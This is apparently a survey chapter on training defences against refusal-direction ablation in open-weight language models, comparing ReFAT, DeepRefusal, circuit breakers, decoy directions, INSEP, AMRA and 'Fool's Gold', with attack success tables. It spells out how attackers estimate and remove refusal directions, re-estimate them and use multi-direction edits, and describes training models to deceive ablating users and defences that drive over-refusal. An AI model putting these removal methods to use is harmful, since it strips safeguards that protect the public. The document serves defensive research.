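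## Defences that train refusal to survive the edit

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing while its activations are intact, so it does not prepare the model to refuse without the refusal direction. Several defences therefore simulate removing that direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway.

Training lowers the loss, which for each token of a target answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.9 normally, but 0.05 with the refusal direction ablated, so the losses are 0.11 and 3.0. Ordinary training uses only the loss of 0.11, so it has little left to correct. Training on the ablated model uses the loss of 3.0 and keeps changing the weights until the model can refuse without that direction.

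Refusal then has to depend on something else in the activations. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, nothing else distinguished the questions about gas and soap. But a real activation has thousands of numbers, and training also changes the earlier layers, so the model can learn to record harmfulness in other parts of the activation too.

The papers that introduced these defences used different attacks, requests and judges, so their success rates don't show which method is best. The results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because later trials retested those methods under common conditions.

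### Refusal feature adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while training it, so that it learns to withstand the attack. This can take a great deal of compute for language models. One earlier method, R2D2, searches for new attack prompts and runs the model more than 2,500 times per training step.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran four kinds of prompt attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Successful attacks tended to shift the models' activations in the opposite direction to refusal. When they reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. Removing the direction therefore imitates much of what a prompt attack does, and it takes less compute because it requires no search for prompts.

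They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible disturbance to the activations, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions, most of which probably have little effect on refusal. An optimised disturbance could be much worse than either.

Their method, ReFAT, minimises this loss:

loss = −½ log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

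ReFAT removes the refusal direction during part of training, which teaches the model to refuse without relying on it. The rest of training keeps the model refusing harmful requests in normal use and answering harmless ones. Because the direction moves as the weights change, ReFAT estimates it again every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It does not remove the direction when the finished model is in use.

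The table shows the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests after ablation, averaged over three automatic judges. The middle column comes from training on the same data without the simulated removal.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In Llama, nearly all the improvement came from simulating the removal. In Gemma, about two thirds of it came from the extra refusal examples alone, so a comparison without the middle column would have overstated ReFAT's contribution.

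Scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.7 points after ReFAT training. Compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous stayed about the same in Llama and Gemma and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral. ReFAT needed about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a text) than ordinary refusal training.

Some attack prompts still worked, particularly ones that made the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues note that they estimated the direction from requests in very different language, and suggest using a more varied set of requests.

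### Removing the direction at random places

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed, varies where the removal happens. In each training batch, it draws a random number Q for every layer and another, M, for every token position within the layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The edit is then:

x' = x − Q·M·r(r·x)

The direction disappears only where both numbers are 1, which happens about a quarter of the time when p = 0.5. The model can't rely on any particular layer or position staying intact, so it has to learn to rebuild the refusal from wherever it was lost.

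Xie and colleagues also place the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before some of the refusals in the training data, which teaches the model to stop partway through such an answer. Most trained refusals begin within the first few words, so a model that has started to comply otherwise tends to continue.

The choice of p affects both protection and over-refusal. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with over-refusal measured on 200 harmless prompts.

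| p | Attack success after ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5, whereas over-refusal rises throughout. A model that never has its refusal direction during training may learn to refuse on vaguer cues, which harmless requests also contain. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5, and their main results show a success rate of 0.2%, compared with 92.5% for the original model. The score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, but MMLU hardly changed.

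Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal estimates one refusal direction before training and uses it throughout. When Xie and colleagues re-estimated the direction during training, the estimates were unstable and ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time. Ablation succeeded 77.4% of the time when they used a separate direction for each layer. ReFAT does both, yet Yu and colleagues reported a success rate of only 10.4% on the same model. The two papers used different training data and attacks, and Xie and colleagues' attack was much more successful on the original model, so resolving the disagreement requires a direct comparison.

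### Training against an edit to the weights

ReFAT and DeepRefusal change activations during training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates an edit to the weights instead. ART estimates a direction at every layer, tries removing each one, and keeps the edited copy most likely to produce harmful answers. It then computes the weight changes that would make that copy less likely to produce those answers, and applies them to the original model.

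The loss combines two quantities:

loss = −ln E + 2R

Here E is the edited copy's average loss on harmful answers, and R is the unedited model's average loss on refusals. Training raises E, which makes harmful answers less likely after the edit, and lowers R, which preserves the ordinary refusals. Because of the logarithm, there is little to gain from making harmful answers even less likely once they are already very unlikely. Raising E from 1 to 2 lowers −ln E by 0.69, but raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it by only about 0.10.

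ART discourages harmful answers from the edited copy without specifying what should replace them. The copy may therefore give evasive or broken replies instead of clear refusals.

On Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, with longer training and a different judge, ablation's success rate fell from 99% to 65%.

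These figures look much worse than those for ReFAT and DeepRefusal, but the test was also much harder because Kuo and colleagues tried many versions of the edit on every request and counted a success if any version worked. In their tests on a Llama-3.1-8B model with SEAM, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, one randomly chosen version succeeded on 4% of requests, while trying all 96 succeeded on 73%. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer could search in the same way.

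Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt, which other developers can combine with defences against fine-tuning. They doubt that this kind of training can be enough while the model still contains the harmful knowledge.

### Refusals that explain themselves

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to give longer refusals instead of simulating the edit. They suspected that ablation works so well because ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, which concentrates the signal behind them in one direction. The longer refusals have three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and an ethical reason for it. Asked how to fake an email address for a scam, such a model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, then describes the harm that scams cause.

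The training data paired 4,289 harmful requests with refusals of this kind, which GPT-4o wrote, and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Training used the standard loss for imitating example answers. The table shows how often each model refused 550 harmful questions before and after ablation.

| Model | Standard refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
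| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Some of the apparent refusals may be incoherent text, which made up 10.9% of the extended-refusal Llama's answers after ablation. Even if the judge counted all of those answers as refusals, the model properly refused 81.8% of the questions, still far above 20.7%.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with models trained on short refusals to the same requests. Extra refusal training alone halved the success of ablation on Gemma-7B in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, so the length and structure of the refusals may not explain all of the resistance to ablation.

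Training on extended refusals lowered MMLU scores by about one point before any attack. Ablation then lowered Llama's score by another 4.6 points and the smaller Qwen model's by 5.2, which are larger drops than usual. This leaves the attacker with a weaker model, but that model would also be a poor guide to the original's knowledge. Ordinary users have to read longer refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

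They attribute the protection to the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless requests. In the smaller Qwen model, ablation reduced this distance by 37.8% with standard refusals but by only 13.4% with extended ones, so the model could still tell the two groups apart. But the remaining distance is still a difference in means, so an attacker could estimate its direction and remove that too.

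### Searching for the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training replaces the fixed edit with a search. For each harmful request, an automated attacker looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model give a harmful answer. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change:

- attacker: choose δ, no longer than ε, to minimise loss(harmful answer | activations + δ)
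- model: choose weights to minimise loss(refusal | activations + δ)

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced this targeted form of the method. Earlier versions pushed the model away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. The attacker uses gradients to find δ and applies it at four layers spread through the model. Because each request gets its own δ, the model can't adapt to a single known direction. Sheshadri and colleagues expected training against changes to activations to generalise better than training on attack prompts, because activations represent more abstract features than the text does.

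The tests covered Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using direct requests and five kinds of attack. On Llama-3-8B, the defence reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. The tested version also perturbed the input embeddings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing later activations. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and compliance with harmless requests stayed above 99%. The defence took nine times as much computation as refusal training, though far less than R2D2.

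None of these attacks was refusal ablation. Yu and colleagues ran ablation on the published Llama-3-8B version, and it still succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% on the original model.

The limits on the simulated attacker may explain this. It can only make changes up to a set size, at four layers, while the model reads the prompt. Ablation removes the component along the refusal direction, however large, and continues to do so while the model writes its answer.

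### Breaking the path to a harmful answer

Representation rerouting, better known as "circuit breakers", targets the harmful answer rather than the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that attackers can get past a refusal in many ways, but that the model must produce similar activations whenever it writes harmful text. If those activations no longer lead to a harmful answer, it shouldn't matter how the attacker avoided the refusal.

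The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, using two losses:

- on harmful text: max(0, cos(x_new, x_old))
- on harmless text: ‖x_new − x_old‖

x_old is the original model's activation and x_new is the trained model's. The loss on harmful text reaches zero when the two are at right angles. The loss on harmless text is the distance between them, so it penalises any change. Training begins with all the weight on the harmful text and gradually shifts it until both losses count equally.

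A model that refuses never produces the activations that the method needs to change, so Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers without the requests. For Llama-3-8B, they also added refusals to the harmless text to preserve the model's ordinary safeguard.

One test attacked the models by altering their activations along directions associated with refusal. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 73.7% to 6.2% on Mistral-7B. Refusals of harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. General ability fell by less than 1%.

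Xie and colleagues report a much larger loss of capability, with Llama's score on arithmetic word problems falling from 75.4% to 42.8%. But their arithmetic and MMLU scores for Mistral with this defence are identical to Llama's, so the Llama figures may be a copying error. They also note that the method tends to produce gibberish instead of a clear refusal. That matters little to a criminal, but a user whose harmless request triggers the defence gets nonsense with no explanation.

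Zou and colleagues reported that attacking the input embeddings of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers succeeded 9.6% of the time. A month after their paper appeared, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a success rate of 100%.

### When the attacker estimates the direction again

Training against one estimate of the refusal direction may not protect against another. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones by an average of (0, 4, 0), so the refusal direction is (0, 1, 0). Training with that direction removed might teach the model to record harmfulness in the third number as well, making the average difference (0, 4, 3). Removing (0, 1, 0) then leaves a difference of 3, which may be enough for a refusal. But an attacker who re-estimates the direction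 from the trained model would get (0, 0.8, 0.6), and removing that leaves no average difference.

An attacker who repeats the estimate on the defended model gets (0, 0.8, 0.6) instead, and removing that direction makes the two averages equal again. Refusal would survive only if it also depended on something this estimate does not capture, such as a difference in the spread of the two groups or a signal along another direction at a later layer.

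Xie and colleagues tested this by estimating the direction from both the original model and the defended one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | Defence | Direction from original model | Direction from defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-7B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Representation rerouting | 48.0% | 1.2% |
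| Llama-2-7B | Representation rerouting | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Representation rerouting | 27.8% | 39.5% |

A tester who used only the original model's refusal direction would have concluded that DeepRefusal protects Llama-2-7B completely. But on Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting, the original model's direction worked far better than one estimated from the defended model. A tester needs to try both, since an attacker can often download the original model too.

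Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of finding a direction, including the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. None succeeded more than 1.3% of the time against DeepRefusal. But they tested these only on Llama-3-8B, where the new estimate had already failed, and not on Llama-2-7B, where it had worked.

ReFAT and ART partly address the problem by re-estimating the refusal direction as training proceeds. But their estimates still come from the developer's own requests, and an attacker can use different requests, another layer or another token position. An attacker can also remove several directions at once. Brugere and colleagues point to a multi-direction attack that defeats representation rerouting, even though removing a single direction does not. They trace the weakness to the fact that, under most of these defences, harmful and harmless requests still produce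 clearly separate groups of activations, so an attacker can find another direction that separates them.

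## Defences that hide or disguise the refusal direction

Because an attacker can estimate a new refusal direction from a defended model, several newer defences interfere with the estimate. The model still refuses much as before, but an attacker can no longer learn how to remove refusal by comparing harmful with harmless requests.

Moving the refusal signal to a new direction is not enough to stop ablation, because attackers estimate the direction from the released model and so find the new one. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rotated the refusal direction of Llama-3-8B by 60 degrees, and ablation still succeeded 68% of the time.

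These defences also require the original weights to stay private, because anyone who can download an unprotected copy can ablate that instead. The published experiments use models such as Llama 3, whose original weights are already public, so they can test whether a method works but don't protect those models.

### A decoy at right angles to refusal

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a larger signal next to the refusal signal. It takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each neuron measures a, the activation's component along the refusal direction, and adds a vector along a decoy direction u, which is at right angles to refusal:

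added vector = s·βa²σ(βa)·u

The defender chooses the constants s and β. σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from very negative to very positive, so the neuron adds almost nothing when a is far below zero. When a is large and positive, the decoy grows with the square of a.

Suppose a is 4 for a typical harmful request and 1 for a typical harmless one, and s and β are both 1. The neuron adds 15.7 units of decoy to the harmful request and 0.7 to the harmless one, so the two requests differ by 3 along the refusal direction and by 15 along the decoy. An attacker who subtracts the averages and scales the result to length 1 gets (0.20, 0.98), which is 79 degrees from the refusal direction.

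Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the attacker's directions can match refusal. In words, it is:

overlap ≤ (refusal signal in the contrast) / (strength of the weakest direction removed)

In symbols:

‖Π_R Π_k(C)‖ ≤ ‖Π_R C‖ / σ_k(C)

The contrast C is a matrix of differences between harmful and harmless activations, with one column if the attacker uses the difference in means. The attacker removes the k strongest directions in C, and σ_k(C) is the strength of the weakest of these. Π_k keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the removed directions, and Π_R keeps only the part that drives refusal. An overlap of 0 means the attacker's directions are at right angles to refusal, and an overlap of 1 means they include a refusal direction exactly.

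In the example, the refusal signal is 3 and the estimated direction has strength √(3² + 15²) = 15.3, so the overlap is at most 3/15.3 = 0.20. Without the decoy it would be 3/3 = 1.

Refusal can fail even when the estimated direction overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. Removing the estimated direction at this layer still makes the two requests identical, so the 3 units of refusal signal disappear along with the decoy. Refusal survives only if the model produces the signal again without the decoy. If a later layer adds 3 units along the refusal direction and the attacker removes the same estimated direction there, the refusal signal loses only 3 × 0.196 × 0.196, or about 0.12 units.

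DDO therefore also trains the decoy directions, leaving the rest of the model's weights unchanged. The training aims to make the model keep refusing harmful requests, keep answering harmless ones as before, start its refusals with a word such as "Sorry", and give nearly the same output after a simulated ablation as before it. Without the aim about the first word, the model could begin with "Sure" and then refuse halfway through the sentence.

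In Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded 85% of the time with no defence, 72% with random decoys, 43% when training left out the simulated ablation, and 1.8% with the full method. The random decoys were also at right angles to refusal, so the angle alone gives little protection.

Muhamed and colleagues recommend starting the decoys at or before the layers where ablation stops refusal, because decoys can disrupt refusal when placed among those layers. In Gemma-2-9B, decoys among those layers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 93% to 68% before any attack, while decoys placed earlier left it at 93%.

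### What the theorem assumes

For DDO specifically, the limit becomes:

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k(A) − ρ)

Here σ_k(A) is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy signal, ρ is the strength of everything else in the contrast, and ρ_R is the strength of the refusal signal within that remainder. In the example, the decoy has strength 15 and the remainder is all refusal, with strength 3, so the limit is 3/(15 − 3) = 0.25, slightly looser than the 0.20 from the general formula.

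The result assumes that the k-th decoy signal is stronger than everything else in the contrast. It also assumes that the decoys are at right angles to one another and to every direction that drives refusal. DDO enforces this only for one estimated refusal direction at each layer. If a model has several refusal directions, a decoy could overlap with one that the defender missed.

The theorem also covers only a fixed contrast, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who removes one direction, runs the edited model on the same requests, and estimates the direction again from the new activations. On a version of Llama-3-8B with eight groups of decoy neurons, the attack success rate was zero after one round and 65% after five.

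An attacker who knows about DDO might instead try to find the altered neurons and switch them off. The obvious method is to look for neurons that respond to the refusal direction, but the attacker's estimate of that direction is wrong. In the middle layers of three protected models, the estimate was nearly perpendicular to the original refusal direction, so the altered neurons did not stand out clearly from ordinary ones. Switching off the suspected neurons restored some harmful answers, but fewer than the undefended model gave after ablation.

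### One strong decoy or several weaker ones

In theory, a single decoy protects poorly against an attacker who removes two directions, because the second may be the refusal direction itself. The defender can add more decoys, but if their total strength is limited, each has to be weaker. Muhamed and colleagues limit the sum of the squared strengths to B². Under that limit, the best protection against the removal of k directions is k decoys, each with a strength of B/√k.

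The table continues the example, with B = 15 and a refusal signal of 3. Its values come from the general formula, on the assumption that the decoy signals vary independently.

| Decoys | Strength of each | Limit on overlap | Removed directions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 0.28 | up to 2 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.40 | up to 4 |

Adding neurons doesn't automatically add independent decoys. If four neurons all measure the same component a, their signals rise and fall together, so the attacker can remove most of the combined signal as one direction. In Llama-3-8B, the strongest decoy signal from four such neurons was 145 times as strong as the next. DDO can make the neurons measure slightly different directions, which reduced this ratio to 15.

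Experiments fit the predicted trade-off only loosely. Going from one decoy per layer to four raised the success rate of removing one direction from 10% to 27%, and lowered that of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%. But with eight decoys, removing one direction succeeded only 14% of the time. With one decoy, removing two directions succeeded 1% of the time, although in theory the defence gives no protection in that case. In a separate test of DDO in which all neurons measured the same direction, the success rate rose from 4% when one direction was removed to 39% when 16 were, which is closer to the prediction.

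### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to reduce the difference that the attacker measures instead of hiding it behind a larger one. It uses each request's position along the estimated refusal direction, r·x, and defines separability as:

separability = (difference between the group averages)² / (variance of harmful group + variance of harmless group)

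If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1, separability is 4²/(1 + 1) = 8. Halving every activation would halve the gap to 2 and cut each variance to 0.25, so separability would still be 2²/(0.25 + 0.25) = 8. The model therefore can't lower the score just by shrinking its activations. It has to bring the averages together or increase the spread within each group. At one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33.

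At each training step, INSEP draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It estimates the refusal direction from those, as an attacker would, and adjusts the weights to make the two groups harder to tell apart. The next step uses new requests and a new estimate, so the model can't adapt to a single direction.

A model could reach zero separability by treating all requests alike, which would destroy refusal. INSEP prevents this with three more terms in its loss:

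loss = λ₁·(separability / initial separability) + λ₂·R + λ₃·C + λ₄·P

R is low when the model reproduces the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and C is low when it reproduces the original's answers to harmless ones. P is low when the model still refuses after prefilling. The λ values set how much each term counts. INSEP leaves out cases where the original model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one, so training doesn't reinforce those mistakes.

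Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with some terms left out. Without the separability term, the harm score after standard ablation was 0.38, compared with 0.05 for the full method. Without C, the harm score stayed low, but on average about 40% of the model's answers were incoherent.

### How refusal survives without the linear signal

INSEP removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests along only one kind of direction. Tests on Llama-3.2-1B measured how often a random harmful request lay further along a given direction than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. Training reduced this rate from 99.7% to 48.8% along the difference in means, but the rate was still 99.9% along a "whitened" direction, which accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction.

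The model can thus still distinguish the groups, so an attacker might try removing the whitened direction instead. On the undefended model, this produced a harm score of 0.40, while removing the difference in means produced 0.54. On the INSEP model, the scores were 0.04 and 0.03. The whitened direction separates requests even at the first layer of the undefended model, before any processing that leads to refusal. It probably reflects what the requests are about, and the model doesn't need it to refuse.

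Refusal can depend on a pattern that averages don't reveal. Suppose one number in the activation is 0 for every harmless request, −3 for half of the harmful ones and +3 for the other half. The harmless and harmful requests both average 0, so the difference in means is 0 for this number. But a later layer can still distinguish them by computing the number's absolute value, which is 3 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. Neural networks can compute absolute values because their layers are not purely linear.

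This example shows only that such a signal is possible. Brugere and colleagues did not identify the pattern their models use. In the example, an attacker who compared the variances of the two groups instead of their averages would find the signal immediately, since the variance is 9 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones.

INSEP also trains on activations at only the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who estimated the refusal direction at that token got a harm score of 0.04, but one who used the token before that got 0.13. Training on the last five tokens made the model more resistant to attackers who search those positions, but took more than three times as many training steps.

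### Replacing the signal with an alias

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, has the defender remove the refusal direction before the attacker can, and put a substitute in its place. The method, AMRA, edits the weights that write to the activations. If a layer was about to write y, the edited layer writes:

y' = y − r(r·y) + v(r·y)

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third puts the same amount of signal into v, a small random vector used as the alias. AMRA then edits the later-layer weights that read the activations so that they turn the alias back into approximately the original signal. The model still refuses, but the signal passed between layers is much weaker.

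In the earlier example with two numbers, the question about poison gas was at (3, 5), the question about soap was at (3, 1), and r was (0, 1). If a layer was about to write those values and v is (0.03, 0.01), it now writes (3.15, 0.05) for gas and (3.03, 0.01) for soap. The distance between them falls from 4 to 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between requests.

The difference is small but linear. An attacker who could measure it precisely could find and remove v, so the protection depends on the attacker's estimate being noisy. The edits also affect harmless text whenever its activations have a component along the refusal direction, and the later layers correct for this only approximately.

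AMRA's results differed greatly between two models. Truong measured them with a score that is higher when a model leans more towards refusing. For Llama-3-8B, the score after ablation was 5.7 without AMRA and 7.8 with it, compared with about 10 before any attack, while accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 70.2% to 68.8% with AMRA. For Gemma-2-9B, the score after ablation was −16.0 without AMRA and −1.3 with it, still far below the 7.2 before the attack, and arithmetic accuracy fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes Gemma's larger loss of accuracy to its settings, which replaced four directions in each edited matrix instead of one.

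### Giving attackers answers they can't trust

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will remove refusal, and changes the answers they get afterwards. The edited model gives fluent, confident instructions, but many contain an error that would make the procedure fail. The aim is to make the model too unreliable to act on, which doesn't require every answer to be wrong. Computer security has long used similar tricks, such as fake documents for intruders to steal.

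Russinovich first ablates the original model and collects its harmful answers. The ablated model then rewrites each answer with one critical element changed, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. The defence trains on these flawed answers with refusal ablation simulated, and on normal behaviour without it:

loss = −log P(flawed answer | harmful request, direction removed) − log P(refusal | harmful request) + 2D

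D measures how far the model's answers to harmless requests differ from the original model's. The formula resembles ReFAT's, but Fool's Gold trains the model to mislead when the refusal direction is missing, while ReFAT trains it to refuse.

After this stage, the model still gives many usable answers when ablated. In the next stage, the ablated model generates 16 answers to each training request, and a judge sorts them into flawed and usable. Training then makes the flawed answers more likely than the usable ones. This process can repeat for up to eight rounds.

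Training can make a behaviour appear almost only after ablation. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase on certain prompts, either with or without simulating ablation during training. With simulated ablation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real ablation and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78% before and 0.14% after.

Russinovich applied the full defence to eight models and tested them on chemical and biological requests that were not in the training data. Seven met the study's criteria. Qwen3.5-9B did not, because it gave flawed answers only 20% of the time after ablation and the minimum was 40%. The table shows four of the seven that passed. The last column gives the share of 24 requests for which an attacker could reconstruct a fully correct procedure from 64 answers.

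| Model | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, Fool's Gold | Reconstructed with Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | no valid test |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

These percentages come from an AI judge. A specialist who checked a sample was stricter, and correcting for this roughly halved the defence's estimated effect, though the effect remained positive.

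Reconstruction takes the most common value for each critical element across answers. If 40% of answers give the correct value and six wrong values appear in 10% each, the correct value is still the most common, even though most answers are wrong. On Qwen3.5-27B, the errors were scattered enough for this to work on most requests. Qwen3-14B often repeated the same errors. In a larger test with 74 requests, an attacker who accepted only clear majorities would have trusted 15 reconstructed procedures, 10 of which contained a false critical element.

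An attacker can also fine-tune the ablated model to repair it, but the repair depends on correct information. In one test, Russinovich fine-tuned the defended Qwen3-14B on 100 harmful answers from another developer's ablated model. Flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical elements that the model stated correctly rose from 16% to 38%. When the training answers contained deliberate errors, the fine-tuning repaired nothing. Rewarding the model only for complying left most of its answers flawed, because confident wrong answers are rewarded as readily as correct ones.

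### Objections to deception

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous, because a wrong quantity could cause an accident that the correct one would not. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers after ablation were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Screening the training examples might lower this figure, but the study did not show how to make the errors reliably safe.

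The people misled may include researchers who use ablated models for legitimate security work and people who download them without knowing their history. The errors also spread beyond the subjects in the training data. When asked for harmful procedures on other subjects, the ablated Qwen3-14B gave flawed answers 41% of the time with the defence and 8% without it. Even before ablation, the defended gpt-oss-20b stated wrong values in ordinary laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often than the original model.

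Russinovich proposes warning users in the model's documentation that edited versions may give false answers. The warning would not necessarily defeat the defence, because attackers would still not know which answers were wrong. But someone who publishes an edited copy could leave the warning out, so the people who download that copy, who need the warning, might not see it. The same training method could let a malicious developer plant misleading behaviour in a model that seems normal. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

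The defence does nothing against prompts that get past refusal without editing the model. Such prompts nearly always worked on the defended Qwen3-14B, and 19% of the resulting answers were flawed, about the same as for the original model. The defence is designed this way because a model that gave false answers before any edit could mislead ordinary users.

Deception also makes the model harder to evaluate. A tester who counts how often the ablated model complies will conclude that the defence failed completely, while one who checks its written answers may wrongly conclude that it lacks dangerous knowledge. The defended models scored about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, so they still had that knowledge. To measure what such a model knows, evaluators need the developer to give them the version from before the defence was applied.

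## Head-to-head trials of the defences

Two teams compared many of these defences under common conditions in 2026. Brugere and colleagues, who designed INSEP, tested more models and more kinds of attack. Muhamed and colleagues, who designed DDO, let the attacker re-estimate the refusal direction after each edit. Each team's defence did well in its own trial, and the teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about some of the others.

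### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues trained seven defences on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The defences were INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA, representation rerouting, LAT and Booster, which is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. They attacked each model with standard ablation, the corrected edit of Marshall and colleagues, an edit that removes a set of directions, the automated tool Heretic, and prefilling. Including repeated training runs and repeated attacks, they measured harm 33 times for each defence on each model.

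The table shows averages over the models. Higher composites are better, and the worst-case version counts only the most successful attack.

| Defence | Average composite | Worst-case composite | Average harm | Models where it scored below no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0 of 8 |
| Rerouting | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2 of 8 |
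| Booster | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 3 of 8 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.50 | |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 4 of 7 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on each of the eight models. Another defence beat its worst-case score only on Mistral-7B, where rerouting scored 0.58 and INSEP 0.56, even though 38% of the rerouted model's answers were incoherent.

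A defence can score worse than no defence if it fails to stop the attacks or damages the model. Average harm was higher with ReFAT than with no defence. AMRA kept harm low, but only 19% of Gemma-2-2B's answers were coherent with it. LAT almost eliminated harm on Llama-3.2-1B by making the model refuse about 87% of harmless requests.

Standard ablation gave harm scores of only 0.10 on the undefended Phi-4 and 0.12 on the undefended Gemma-2-2B, so a low score after that attack is little evidence that a defence works on those models. Heretic is a better test because it raised harm to about 0.85 on both undefended models. With INSEP in place, harm after Heretic was only 0.004 on Phi-4 and 0.07 on Gemma-2-2B.

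### DDO and the trained defences

Muhamed and colleagues ran their main comparison on Llama-3-8B, using published versions of six trained defences. Three of these were not in the other trial. RepBend extends rerouting with terms that reshape the activations for harmful text. Triplet moves the activations for harmful requests towards those for refusals and away from those for compliance, and Triplet-Adv does the same while disturbing the activations during training.

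The table shows how often attacks succeeded, with the figures for ordinary ablation averaged over four variants. The last column shows how often the unattacked model fully answered harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Heretic | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Rerouting | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |
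| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 30.0% | 96.8% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.0% | 98.0% |

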